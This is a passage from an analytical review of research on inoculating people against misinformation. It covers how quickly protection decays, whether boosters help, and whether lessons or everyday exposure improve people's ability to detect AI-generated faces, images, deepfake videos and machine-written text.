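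The largest international test is more discouraging. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) wrote six inoculations and recruited 6,816 people to test them. One explained how far climate scientists agree, another explained why they deserve trust, and a third prompted people to think about accuracy. Participants then read 20 real tweets containing climate disinformation. The tweets weakened their belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations and their ability to tell true climate claims from false ones by 0.14. The inoculations did almost nothing to prevent this, and every protective effect was below 0.20.

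Five of the six texts made people more motivated to resist persuasion, by between 0.11 and 0.26. If motivation were enough, these people should have been noticeably better protected. But the texts were short and gave general reasons to trust climate science, without answering the tweets point by point. They resemble the supportive essays that protected McGuire's students so poorly, so the results may apply more to that kind of defence than to refutation.

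Plain warnings seem to be worse. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Hoes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about several well-known interventions in their 2024 paper, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. Stafford counts this among the evidence against inoculation, but Leder and colleagues cite it as evidence about media literacy tips, which needn't include a weakened example. They add that the same research found no fall in people's overall trust in media or institutions, so the doubts were about particular true headlines.

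People who keep hearing about deepfakes without learning how to check anything are getting something close to a plain warning. Van der Linden and colleagues are less worried about this than the critics. They say some scepticism may be healthy, because reputable outlets also publish sensational headlines, and some may result from tests that contain more false items than true ones.

### The size of the gain

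A deliberate dose probably improves discrimination a little. The pooled estimates are 0.08 from the critics and 0.20 from Lu and colleagues, who used a more generous measure. Careful feedback can increase the gain, and the best result so far is 0.39, from one game. A fair guess is that a well-designed dose improves discrimination by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations soon after treatment, in people who know they are taking a test.

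In the large *Bad News* study, players' areas under the curve had a standard deviation of about 0.18. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations therefore means that a person shown 100 pairs of headlines, one true and one false in each, would pick out the true one in three or four more pairs than before. The *Harmony Square* result would mean about seven more pairs.

All of these experiments used written headlines and posts, so they don't show how much people could learn about cloned voices or fake video. They suggest a rough value of about 3 percentage points for *g* in the formula *B* = *n* × *g* × *r* × *t* × *u*, compared with 12 in the invented example. If each of the other four factors is still one half, the public would become about a fifth of a percentage point more accurate.

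## How long does the protection last?

Most inoculation experiments test people within minutes of the lesson, but early exposure has to protect people until better fakes arrive, which can take months or years. It therefore matters how quickly the effect shrinks (decay) and whether later reminders or repetitions (boosters) can restore it.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues set out to measure how long protection against misinformation lasts in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. Earlier evidence was thin. They cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found signs that protection starts to decay after about two weeks and a lack of evidence for an older idea that it grows at first, while people think over what they have learned.

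### A month of forgetting

The team ran five experiments with 11,759 Americans, using a text, a game and a short video. In the text experiment, 1,825 people either did a word-sorting task or read a message about how far climate scientists agree, which included a warning about misleading petitions. They then saw one of these petitions, immediately or after a median of 8 or 29 days, and estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet. The petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80% among people who had not read the message. Among those who had just read it, the average rose from 85% to 92%.

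In the game experiment, 674 people either played *Bad News* or did not, and rated how reliable misleading posts were. In the largest video experiment, people watched a 30-second clip about emotionally manipulative language and then judged neutral and manipulative posts.

The table gives the effect sizes compared with untreated people, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Treatment | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
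|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.90) | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.56) | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.47) | 0.48 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Game | 0.78 (0.54 to 1.02) | 0.24 (−0.01 to 0.50) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.36) | Not measured | 0.23 (0.09 to 0.37) | 0.44 (0.30 to 0.58), best of three boosters |

The game's effect was no longer statistically significant by day 9, but that doesn't prove it had gone. Nearly half the participants due back after a month dropped out, and the groups averaged 135 people instead of the intended 220. It is also not entirely clear what faded, because the researchers looked only at ratings of misleading posts. Players may have lost some general suspicion along with any skill at spotting them.

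### Half-lives

A half-life is the time an effect takes to shrink by half. If an effect falls from *d*₁ to *d*₂ over *t* days, its half-life over that period is

*t* × ln 2 ÷ ln(*d*₁ ÷ *d*₂).

For the text, the effect fell from 0.74 to 0.38 in 8 days, a half-life of about 8 days. It then fell from 0.38 to 0.28 over the next 21 days, a half-life of about 47 days. So people seem to forget a lot in the first week and much less after that. If the effect had kept halving about every 8 days, only about 0.07 would have remained on day 29, a quarter of the measured value.

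The confidence intervals for day 8 and day 29 overlap so much that the effect may not have fallen at all after the first week, or may have nearly vanished by day 29. A constant half-life of 15 days would not match the averages but would stay within all three intervals. In a Bayesian analysis, the team also found only weak evidence that any protection remained on day 29.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, found a similar pattern with *Bad Vaxx*, a 15-minute game about vaccine misinformation. They tested each person once, on a random day within a month of playing. The effect was 0.76 over the first ten days, 0.28 over the next ten and 0.31 over the last ten, and only the first was significant. These estimates fit a steep drop followed by a plateau, but the interval around 0.76 runs from 0.04 to 1.47, so they are too imprecise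 to establish much.

This evidence can't establish whether a lesson learned from one generation of AI models would last until the next, because a month of data is consistent with very different rates of decay. If the text's effect kept halving every 47 days, about 0.03 would remain after six months and nothing measurable after two years. But a power curve, which flattens over time, can also fit all three averages, and it would leave about 0.18 after six months and 0.12 after two years.

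An anonymous reviewer in the *Peer Review File* thought it unfair to call 30 days "long-term" or to keep using the vaccine metaphor, since childhood vaccines work for years or decades. The researchers replied that memory research counts anything beyond a few seconds as long-term. They kept the word in their title but added a warning that psychological inoculation protects people less than a vaccine does and wears off sooner.

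### The test is part of the treatment

Maertens and colleagues report both that the video's protection lasted a month and that it lost significance within two weeks. Both fit their data because the experiments tested people at different times. In one, with 2,219 people, each person judged posts only once, either straight after the video or two weeks later. In the largest, everyone judged posts straight after the video and again after 29 days, and the effect fell only from 0.30 to 0.23. The researchers think the immediate test worked as a booster.

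In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) had some people watch an inoculation video and then judge social media posts, while others only watched the video. Two days later, the effect was 0.42 among those who had judged posts right after the video and 0.01 among those who hadn't. A game produced very similar results, and people who took the immediate test also remembered the lesson better.

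This weakens the case for early exposure, because people who come across a fake in daily life don't usually practise on more examples afterwards. Maertens told New College, Oxford, in an interview for *Psychological 'booster shots' could strengthen resistance to misinformation according to new study*, that inoculation in the real world typically leaves out the practice stage, and that protection can then disappear almost entirely within a couple of days.

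The fraction of the gain that remains (*r* in the formula for the average benefit) was about 0.4 for the text after a month, 0.3 for *Bad News* after nine days, and 0.8 after a month for the video followed by an immediate test. Without that test, the fraction for the video was close to zero after two days. An *r* of 0.5 therefore looks high for a single lesson without practice, even over a few weeks.

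*Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021) had linked regular testing to longer-lasting protection a few years earlier. In one experiment, people played *Bad News* or *Tetris* and then rated headlines at regular intervals. The effect of *Bad News* stayed stable for at least three months. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the regular tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months.

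In *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020) report that, without regular tests, players' average rating of fake headlines fell from 3.14 to 2.64 on the seven-point scale after the game, then rose to 2.90 two months later. Their average rating of real headlines also fell, from 4.62 to 4.23, but returned to 4.60. The added suspicion may therefore have worn off faster than the skill. With regular tests, the average rating of real headlines fell from 5.71 to 5.30 after the game and was 5.18 at the end, so testing may have sustained the suspicion too. These results are hints at most, since each group had fewer than 60 players and rated only three real headlines, too few for the researchers to trust the average.

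### Memory or motivation

If people lose protection because they forget, a booster should remind them of the lesson. If they lose it because they stop caring, it should alarm them again. The last experiment in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* compared the two. About nine days after the first video, people watched one of four things:

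- a memory video, which explained again how emotional language misleads people but dropped the warnings and the emotional music
- a threat video, which kept the music and the warnings but explained nothing
- the original video again
- an unrelated video

Twenty days later the effect was 0.44 for the memory video, 0.26 for the threat video, 0.25 for the repeat and 0.23 for the unrelated video. Only the memory video was clearly better than no booster. By a rough calculation, the gap between those two groups is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, 60 percent of the original participants had dropped out by then, and those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

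The researchers also quizzed people on the lesson and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. Across the text, game and video experiments, quiz scores best predicted who would resist later. Motivation mattered less. In the game experiment, it had no significant direct effect on people's ratings and seemed to help only because motivated people remembered more.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Attentive people probably remember more and also judge posts better, so a link between memory and judgment doesn't prove that better memory causes better judgment. The threat video didn't raise motivation, so we can't tell from it what higher motivation would have achieved. Banas, who reviewed the paper, doubted that the video could ever have worked, because it gave people nothing to think through.

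Some results fit the memory account poorly. People who saw the original video twice did slightly better on the memory quiz than people who saw the memory video, yet they were no better at judging posts than people who had no booster. Playing a five-minute sequel to *Bad News* also improved memory of the lesson but had no significant effect on ratings at 29 days. A second reading of the climate text greatly improved memory, but its advantage over a single reading, 0.19, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Remembering a lesson is apparently necessary, or at least helpful, for applying it, but people can remember it and still not apply it.

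Research on corrections gives the memory account some independent support. Swire-Thompson (2022) had 612 people rate true and false claims, told some of them which were which, and questioned them again a month later. Many had gone back to believing the false claims. Most of them had forgotten the correction, and few remembered it but rejected it. Memory accounted for 66 percent of the variation in how far people's beliefs slid back.

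### Five months on Instagram

One recent result seems to contradict this pattern of decay. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed 375,597 Instagram users in Britain, aged 18 to 34, a 19-second video warning about emotional manipulation, with the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example. Between one and ten days later, some users saw a quiz in their feeds on which manipulation technique another invented headline used. Of those who had watched the video, 59.6 percent answered correctly, compared with 38.2 percent of a control group, an advantage of 21 percentage points. Five months later, the advantage was 22 points.

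It is encouraging that such a short video reached so many people during ordinary scrolling, for about $8 per thousand showings. But the 21 points come from 806 answers, and the treated and control groups were selected differently. The treated group included only people who had watched at least half of the video, 12 percent of those it reached, and fewer than one in a hundred of them answered the quiz. The control group came from users born in April, July or October who had not seen the video, and about one in 300 of them answered. Birth month is a sensible substitute for random assignment, but the treated group had chosen to watch an advert about misinformation, and the researchers could not identify which controls would have done the same.

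That kind of selection could also explain why the effect didn't fade. People forget lessons, but a difference in how interested the two groups are in misinformation can easily last five months. The treated group was about three times as likely to click on a link to learn more about misinformation, at the start and five months later, which fits either selection or a lasting treatment effect. The follow-up also drew 432 answers from the control group and only 244 from the treated group, probably from different people than before. The researchers mention most of these problems. They suggest that a single technique is easier to remember than the six in *Bad News*, which may well be part of the reason the effect lasted.

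One headline can't show much about judgement either. According to the appendix, *Prebunking misinformation on social media*, the quiz offered two answers, "fearmongering" and "false dilemma", which is a claim that there are only two options when there are more. In the control group, 249 of 403 people chose "false dilemma", the wrong answer. About half would have been right by guessing, so the question seems to have misled them. The video was about fearmongering, so viewers may have needed only to recognise the idea to answer correctly. The quiz also contained no honest headline, so someone who came away from the video seeing fearmongering in every headline would have answered correctly too.

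Even if the people who watched half the video did gain 21 points, the average gain across all the users the advert reached would be about 2.6 points, assuming everyone else gained nothing.

### Can a steady flow of fakes act as a booster?

If protection fades in weeks but boosters restore it, frequent exposure to fakes might keep the public practiced at spotting them. The experiments provide some support for this argument for gradual release. In the 2021 research, rating headlines periodically was enough to preserve the game's effect. Repeating *Bad Vaxx* after ten days restored its effect, to 0.43 over the following ten days.

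All of those people had first been given a lesson, though. The *Tetris* players in the 2021 experiment rated the same kinds of headlines at the same intervals without one. Over three months, their ratings of fake headlines fell by 0.27 points and their ratings of real ones by 0.38. They became a little more doubtful of both, and with no lesson to reinforce, the repeated ratings made them no better at telling the two apart.

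Exposure also has to make people use what they know, which they don't do when they fail to recognise a fake or when a clip is already labelled. News stories about deepfake scams are mostly alarming, and if they don't explain what the victim could have done, they resemble the threat video, which added almost nothing. The memory account suggests that a useful fake would come soon after the original lesson, require people to judge for themselves whether it was real, and be followed by a reminder of how to decide. Leder and colleagues' findings support adding immediate feedback on whether the decision was right, since players who got it after *Bad News* were still judging headlines better a week later.

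People might give one another such reminders, but the useful details seem to get lost as messages are passed on. Maertens and colleagues asked *Bad Vaxx* players to write messages that would protect people who hadn't played. Strangers who read one showed no significant improvement, with an effect of 0.13. The players' messages often mentioned emotional stories and conspiracy theories, which the game had covered. When the strangers wrote their own messages, they mostly left out those topics and gave general advice, such as checking sources.

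No one knows how many boosters people would need. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers predicted that more than five would make protection last for many months, but their experiments gave people at most one. A bank could test the idea by playing its customers a cloned voice every few weeks, asking whether they would trust it, and then reminding them to hang up and ring back. Real scams will also expose people to cloned voices, but without any explanation of how to respond.

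## Can people be taught to spot synthetic media?

People judge a headline mostly by whether the claim sounds plausible. A fake photograph can also contain a visible mistake, such as a hand with six fingers, which a lesson can teach people to look for. People might therefore learn to spot fake images more easily than fake news, at least while image generators keep making such mistakes.

### Accuracy without a lesson

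In 2024 Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes and found that people had more trouble with images than with audio or video. Newer results depend heavily on the generator. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) used faces of nonexistent people generated by StyleGAN3. Untrained viewers recognised only 31% of these fakes. By a rough calculation from the reported averages, they also judged about 46% of the real faces to be fake, so the fakes looked more real to them than the photographs did, an effect researchers call AI hyperrealism.

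Diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise and power many popular image tools, don't seem to have this effect. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, people called real faces real more often than diffusion-made faces, by 1.35 standard deviations, compared with a gap of 0.45 for voices. Faces were easier to judge than voices, the opposite of what the older meta-analysis would suggest. Knowing the person may not help much either, since *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that people could not tell ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities from photographs.

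### Five lessons compared

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, recruited 1,200 Americans and gave each of them one of five short lessons or none. Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them fake. The lessons were:

- five written hints about common flaws: impossible anatomy, a look that is too perfect, objects that could not work, wrong shadows or reflections, and scenes that make no cultural or historical sense
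- the same hints, each illustrated with a fake and a note on what was wrong with it, such as a man at a mirror whose reflection is holding the toothbrush in the wrong hand
- a game in which players saw the same hints and fakes and had 30 seconds to click on each flaw
- ten rounds of practice on five real and five fake images, with a message after each saying whether the answer was right but not why
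- a paragraph on how image generators work

The main study was exploratory, so the team preregistered their hypotheses and analysis and repeated it with 600 new people. Each cell in the table gives the figure from the main study first, then the figure from the repeat. The last column is a rough estimate, from group averages, of how much each group's discrimination (*d′*) differed from that of people who had no lesson.

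| Lesson | Fakes recognised | Real images recognised | Difference in *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3%, 68.5% | 84.0%, 83.3% | |
| Written hints | 68.8%, 79.8% | 83.0%, 77.7% | 0.16, 0.15 |
| Illustrated hints | 74.3%, 81.1% | 80.0%, 83.1% | 0.21, 0.39 |
| Game | 65.7%, 77.7% | 81.4%, 74.8% | 0.01, −0.02 |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0%, 69.2% | 84.3%, 85.0% | −0.02, 0.09 |
| How generators work | 64.5%, 71.8% | 84.0%, 80.2% | 0.08, −0.02 |

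The illustrated hints worked best both times. People who saw them recognised 13 percentage points more of the fakes, but their judgement improved by less than that, because in the main study they also accepted slightly fewer real images. If half the images had been fake, their overall accuracy would have been about 4.5 points higher than untrained people's in the main study and 6 points higher in the repeat.

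The game seems only to have made people more suspicious of images. In the repeat study, players caught 9 percentage points more of the fakes but also wrongly rejected 8.5 points more of the real images. The drop in accuracy on real images was statistically significant, and the *d′* column shows no gain in either study in the ability to tell real from fake. Critics found the same pattern in *Bad News*, although this game was only a timed quiz with points.

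The evidence is weaker than Geissler and colleagues' conclusion that their lessons did not, on the whole, make people more sceptical of real images. They used equivalence tests, which can show that a difference is too small to matter. To pass, a lesson's whole confidence interval had to fall within 5 points of no difference. They report every test in the main study as inconclusive, although the interval they give for the lesson on how generators work, about 4.7 points either way, falls just inside that limit. The interval for the illustrated hints ran from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9. An inconclusive test leaves open the possibility that the lesson damaged trust. In the repeat, people who saw the illustrated hints recognised real images almost exactly as often as people who had no lesson, which is more reassuring, but the interval still extended to a loss of about 7 points.

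Practice with feedback is most relevant to the argument about early exposure because it resembles falling for a clip and then learning that it was fake, but not how to tell. Participants received feedback on ten judgements in a row, far more than people get in daily life. Yet those who had this practice recognised 60.0% of the fakes, compared with 61.3% for those who had none.

Their average confidence was higher, though, at 74 out of 100 compared with 68. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the practice made people more confident but no more accurate. Many people are overconfident even without practice, according to UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026).

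Geissler and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few. But in an earlier experiment, Nightingale and Farid gave participants feedback on 128 faces, and participants did not improve as they went along. A short tutorial on flaws beforehand did help, raising accuracy by about 10%.

### Lessons made only of fakes

Many lessons show people one fake after another. Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) found a drawback to this in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*. They tested 237 people on 32 faces, half of them real, then gave them two lessons, each followed by a new test. One group saw only fakes with the flaws pointed out. A second group saw real faces followed by a synthetic face of the same race and gender, to give an idea of how a generator works. A third group had both kinds of lesson.

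Across all the groups, people recognised 52% of the fakes before any lesson, 71% after the first and 70% after the second. Over the same three tests, their accuracy on real faces fell from 64% to 59% and then to 57%. Overall accuracy therefore rose from 58% to 65% after the first lesson, then fell slightly to 63% after the second.

The second lesson lowered accuracy on real faces most in the group that had seen only flawed fakes, from 59% to 54%. The other groups lost about a point each. The largest drop was among people in the flawed-fakes group who had started above the median, who recognised 76% of real faces before the first lesson and 54% after the second. Some of that fall would be expected anyway, because people who do unusually well on one test tend to do less well on the next. But people in the other two groups who had also started above the median finished at about 70% or higher.

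Chen and colleagues think the lack of real faces explains the difference, since people who study only fakes never learn what an ordinary photograph looks like. If so, this weakens the argument for early exposure, because the public hears about fakes that somebody has exposed, and hardly anyone publishes a clip to point out that it is genuine. Leder and colleagues' feedback exercises with headlines suggested something similar, since most of the improvement came from learning to trust real news.

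Other face-training studies are harder to interpret. Gray and colleagues gave a five-minute lesson to typical viewers and to super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The lesson showed six flawed StyleGAN3 faces, then ten practice faces with feedback. Typical viewers recognised 51% of the fakes after the lesson, compared with 31% for a separate group who had no lesson. Trained super-recognisers recognised 64%, and untrained ones 41%.

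Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, list the study by Gray and colleagues, along with *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, among those in which training made people worse at recognising real images. The figures from Gray and colleagues hardly support that. A rough calculation from their averages suggests that typical viewers mistook a little under half of the real faces for fakes without the lesson and about half with it. Super-recognisers mistook a little over a third either way.

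Much of the rise from 31% to 51% came from the lesson removing viewers' bias towards answering "real". A second experiment avoided that bias by showing a real face and a fake one side by side and asking which was fake. Typical viewers chose correctly 42% of the time without the lesson and 48% with it, so the lesson only brought them to about chance. Super-recognisers improved from 54% to 64%.

### Intelligence analysts

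Kamali and colleagues got a better result on real images. In 2024 they had 32 US government intelligence analysts judge 40 images, listen to an expert for half an hour and then judge another 40. The expert used 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones to explain the same five kinds of flaw as Geissler's hints, and warned the analysts not to rely too much on any single clue.

The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 15.4 points. Their accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points, though that interval is very wide, from 0.7 to 27.7, so their accuracy on fakes can have risen by only about 4. They may have started out too suspicious, perhaps because they knew they were taking a test, and then learned which oddities they could ignore, but this explanation is a guess.

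The design also leaves some doubt about what the expert contributed. Half of the analysts saw one set of images first and half saw the other, which rules out the possibility that the second test was easier. But all of them had both the training and practice on 40 images before the second test. Without an untrained group that took both tests, nobody can separate the effect of the training from the effect of practice. That matters here because chance exposure could conceivably provide practice, but not a 32-slide lesson from an expert.

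The lesson also closely matched the test. Both used images from the same era of diffusion models, and a few of the test images had appeared in the slides, although the team ran a separate analysis without them. The result therefore shows how well people can learn to spot fakes from the same era as their training examples, but leaves open whether they would do as well against a newer generator. The analysts could also zoom in and take as long as they liked over each image, which isn't possible during a phone call.

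### Looking at the whole face

Some researchers have stopped teaching people to look for flaws, because fraudsters can discard any picture with an obvious one. They start from the finding that untrained people often do worse than chance at telling StyleGAN faces from real ones. People who saw no difference would get half of them right, so those who do worse must be noticing some difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

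In the side-by-side experiment, typical viewers who had no lesson picked the fake 42% of the time. If they had instead chosen the face that looked more real to them, they would have been right 58% of the time, more often than viewers who had learned about flaws (48%).

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (2026), Dawel, George and colleagues taught people to attend to six overall qualities of a face: distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. According to Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive, and untrained people often take these qualities as signs that a face is human.

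All 45 people in the main experiment improved on faces they had not seen before. Average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best performers made almost no mistakes. A comparison in which people took the test twice without the training ruled out practice as the explanation, and a Canadian team replicated the result online. The training also improved people's confidence judgments, leaving them surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones.

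A second team developed a similar method after research on headlines. Seabrooke, one of the critics of *Bad News*, helped lead work on a lesson called DISCERN-AI. It teaches people that very polished faces are more likely to be fake and quirky ones more likely to be real, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). It also teaches them to ignore smiles and smooth skin, which don't help distinguish real faces from fake ones.

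The University of Southampton's project plan describes training exercises in which real and fake faces alternate and people guess whether each is real before hearing the answer. Each block of exercises covers one feature that is or isn't useful for telling them apart. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four preregistered experiments with 661 people, who consistently scored below chance without the training and above chance after it.

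This practice resembles the ten rounds that failed in Geissler's experiment, except that people also knew what to look for, so each answer taught them about a particular feature. Telling people whether they were right seems close to useless unless they can use the answer to test a rule.

However, both successes depend on a peculiarity of StyleGAN. Training can produce large gains when it corrects a backwards instinct, but people don't seem to have that instinct about faces made by diffusion models. The advice also conflicts between generators. Geissler's hints, which people used on images from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, treat glossy skin as a warning sign. Dawel's team doesn't yet know whether its training works on faces from other generators.

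### Inoculation against deepfakes

Two experiments have tested whether inoculation works on deepfakes. *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes* reports a preregistered study of 297 people. Some watched a video that warned them about deepfakes, showed them a weakened example and analyzed it, while the others watched an unrelated video. Everyone then classified ten videos as real or fake.

The inoculated group was more accurate, with an effect size of 0.625, much larger than any the headline studies found for telling true from false. The abstract gives a confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.32, which can't be the interval for that effect size because 0.625 is at its very edge. The interval would fit if it refers to the number of correct answers, which would mean the inoculated group got about one more video right out of ten.

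One more right answer in ten is a respectable gain for a single video, and about the same as the analysts' gain after half an hour with an expert. How much of it reflects better judgement depends on the mix of real and fake videos in the test, because if most of the ten were fake, people could have raised their scores by growing more suspicious. The inoculated group also felt more motivated to resist deepfakes and more confident in recognising them. That confidence statistically accounted for the improvement, which fits better with the idea that inoculation teaches people something than with the idea that it mainly alarms them. But people who do well on a test often have good reason to feel confident, so the link doesn't show that confidence made them accurate.

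*Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation* (Zhang, Kim and Scott, 2025), a University of Iowa study, compared passive and active inoculation. One third of the participants read a text about the threat and typical features of deepfakes, one third played a game in which they tried to identify deepfakes, and the rest did neither. Each person then watched one deepfake, either of Joe Biden supporting abortion rights or of Donald Trump opposing them. Both treatments made the deepfake less credible and made people more willing to look for information and to debunk fakes. Zhang writes in *‘Inoculation’ helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds* that the researchers had expected the game to work better but found that both forms helped.

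Nobody in this experiment watched a genuine video of a politician after the lesson, so it can't separate better judgement from added suspicion.

The experiment did measure whether people believed the message, which the other studies leave out. Deepfakes that argued against a viewer's own position increased agreement with their false claims. So a lesson can make a video less credible while the video still shifts people's views towards its claims, as Fransen and colleagues feared about training that only teaches recognition.

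### Two or three weeks later

After two weeks, none of the five lessons in Geissler's main study gave a statistically significant advantage. People who had seen the illustrated hints recognised 68.4% of the fakes, against 63.5% for those who had no lesson. But about 30% of the participants had dropped out by then, and a 5-point advantage is hard to confirm with the number who remained. In the repeat study, the illustrated hints still gave a significant advantage after two weeks. People who had seen them recognised 77.5% of the fakes, against 68.9% for those who had no lesson.

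The advantage in catching fakes shrank by more than 60 percent in the main study and by about 30 percent in the repeat, which suggests very different rates of forgetting. The rates are closer when real images are counted too, because in the repeat, people who had seen the illustrated hints were as good as anyone at recognising real images on the first day but 3 points worse than the untrained group two weeks later. The gain in *d′*, which takes in both kinds of image, fell from 0.21 to 0.08 in the main study and from 0.39 to 0.16 in the repeat. About two fifths of the gain remained each time, which is close to the figure for the climate text after a month, though with samples this small the agreement may be luck.

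The effects of DISCERN-AI may have lasted longer. People still scored above chance in a surprise test 20 days later, even though they had taken a shortened version of the lesson. This is the best evidence so far that the effects of training people to spot fakes can last beyond the day of the lesson.

In both projects, however, everyone took a test right after the lesson. Capewell and colleagues found that such a test slows forgetting, so people who only read a newspaper's guide to spotting AI images may forget the advice much sooner.

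## Does everyday exposure teach people without instruction?

Everyone in the training experiments got some kind of lesson. Gradual release mostly exposes the public to fakes without one, so the case for it depends on people learning on their own. That may be possible, since many people can recognise canned laughter or a dubbed film without having studied either. But participants in Geissler and colleagues' study showed no measurable learning from ten practice images, even though they were given the answer after each one.

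### People who see a lot of AI

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports the most encouraging figures. In an online quiz that ran from August 2025 to January 2026, 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits, half of them photographs and half made by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. On average they got 85% right, better than the untrained people in the training studies.

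After the quiz, people rated how often they were exposed to AI, from "never" to "daily", and those who reported more exposure tended to have done better. The correlation was 0.25 among the 1,330 people who used phones and 0.13 among the 334 who used computers. Exposure was therefore associated with about 6% of the variation in people's rankings on phones and less than 2% on computers (the squares of the correlations).

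Age mattered far more. Accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age on phones and by 0.23 on computers, or about 24 and 9 points between the ages of 25 and 65. By Kim and Kim's figures, exposure to AI images accounted for only about 5% of the decline with age on phones.

When the analysis also adjusted for age, sex, confidence, attitude to AI and the clues people looked for, one standard deviation more exposure went with accuracy 0.07 standard deviations higher among phone users. An equivalent increase in confidence went with accuracy 0.28 standard deviations higher, and an equivalent increase in age with accuracy 0.40 lower. Adjusting for confidence may hide part of any learning from exposure, because people who learned to spot fakes would probably have become more confident too.

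Even the unadjusted correlation doesn't show that anyone learned from exposure. People can only report the AI images they recognised. Someone who mistakes every AI portrait in their feed for a photograph will say they hardly ever see one, so poor detection can cause low reported exposure. An interest in photography might also lead people to look at more AI images and judge them better. Kim and Kim acknowledge that their design doesn't show any improvement over time. To detect improvement, researchers would have to test similar groups of people year after year on the same images.

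The choice of photographs may have made the quiz easier. All 70 came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a research collection of portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Someone could score well by recognising the look of those photographs without knowing much about AI, and four practice portraits with answers gave everyone some idea of the difference. Phone users who said they had looked at texture scored 4 points higher than others, after allowing for age, sex and other clues. Texture is a less reliable clue on social media, where phones and filters have smoothed some real faces too.

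The sample was also unusual. People found the quiz through online communities and friends, and received a title based on their score, which probably attracted those who expected to do well.

### A learning curve that may point the wrong way

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, argue more directly that exposure trains people, suggesting that it may work as "adversarial training". They built JudgeGPT, a website they describe as a "digital vaccine", where people read short news items and use sliders to rate whether a human or a machine wrote each one and whether the news is real or fake. In data from 154 people and 918 ratings, people who said they were more familiar with fake news tended to be better at telling human from machine writing, with a correlation of 0.35.

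People can be familiar with fake news without having seen much AI text. A journalist could rate her familiarity highly after years of reading about Russian troll farms, and she might do well on the sliders because she reads carefully for a living. Loth and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations only suggest hypotheses for experiments to test.

They also report a learning effect. Early in a session, the average rating on the human-or-machine slider fell and then levelled off, which they interpret as people getting better at detecting AI text. But 0 on that slider means "definitely human" and 1 means "definitely machine", so a falling average means people were rating the texts as more human. That is an improvement only if humans had written most of them. In the team's larger study, machines had written about 98% of the texts. If the mix was similar in the first study, people's ratings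 were becoming less accurate.

That larger study, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), covers 2,318 ratings by 1,054 people of human writing and texts from six language models. People rated the two kinds of text almost the same (*d* = 0.04), which suggests that years of public access to chatbots have not taught people to recognise their prose. But only 2% of the texts were human-written. If the ratings followed the same split, only about 46 were of human writing, and the margin of error on *d* would be about 0.3 either way, too wide to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart.

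Loth and colleagues again describe a learning effect, with accuracy rising over the first 15 to 20 items and falling after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake". However, their graph shows average scores, which can change even if the share of correct answers doesn't. The group being averaged also changes, because three quarters of the participants judged 22 items or fewer, so the later part of the curve reflects only an unusually persistent minority. The researchers also state that each of the 1,054 people judged at least five items, which would give at least 5,270 ratings, but they report fewer.

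The correlations in the larger study match those in the first to two decimal places, so they probably don't count as independent confirmation. In their vaccine comparison, Loth and colleagues assume that JudgeGPT gives people immediate feedback. If it does, any learning on the site would be evidence for instruction and not for exposure alone.

### Being able to tell, and thinking to ask

All of these studies measure detection on request, whereas in daily life people have to think of asking whether AI made something.

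Suppose a woman recognises 85% of AI portraits in a quiz, but elsewhere wonders whether a profile picture is fake only one time in 20. If she wonders at random, she will catch about 4% of the fakes. Perfect detection would raise that to 5%, whereas wondering twice as often would raise it to more than 8%. In practice, she would catch more of the crude fakes than the good ones, because crude fakes look odd enough to make her wonder.

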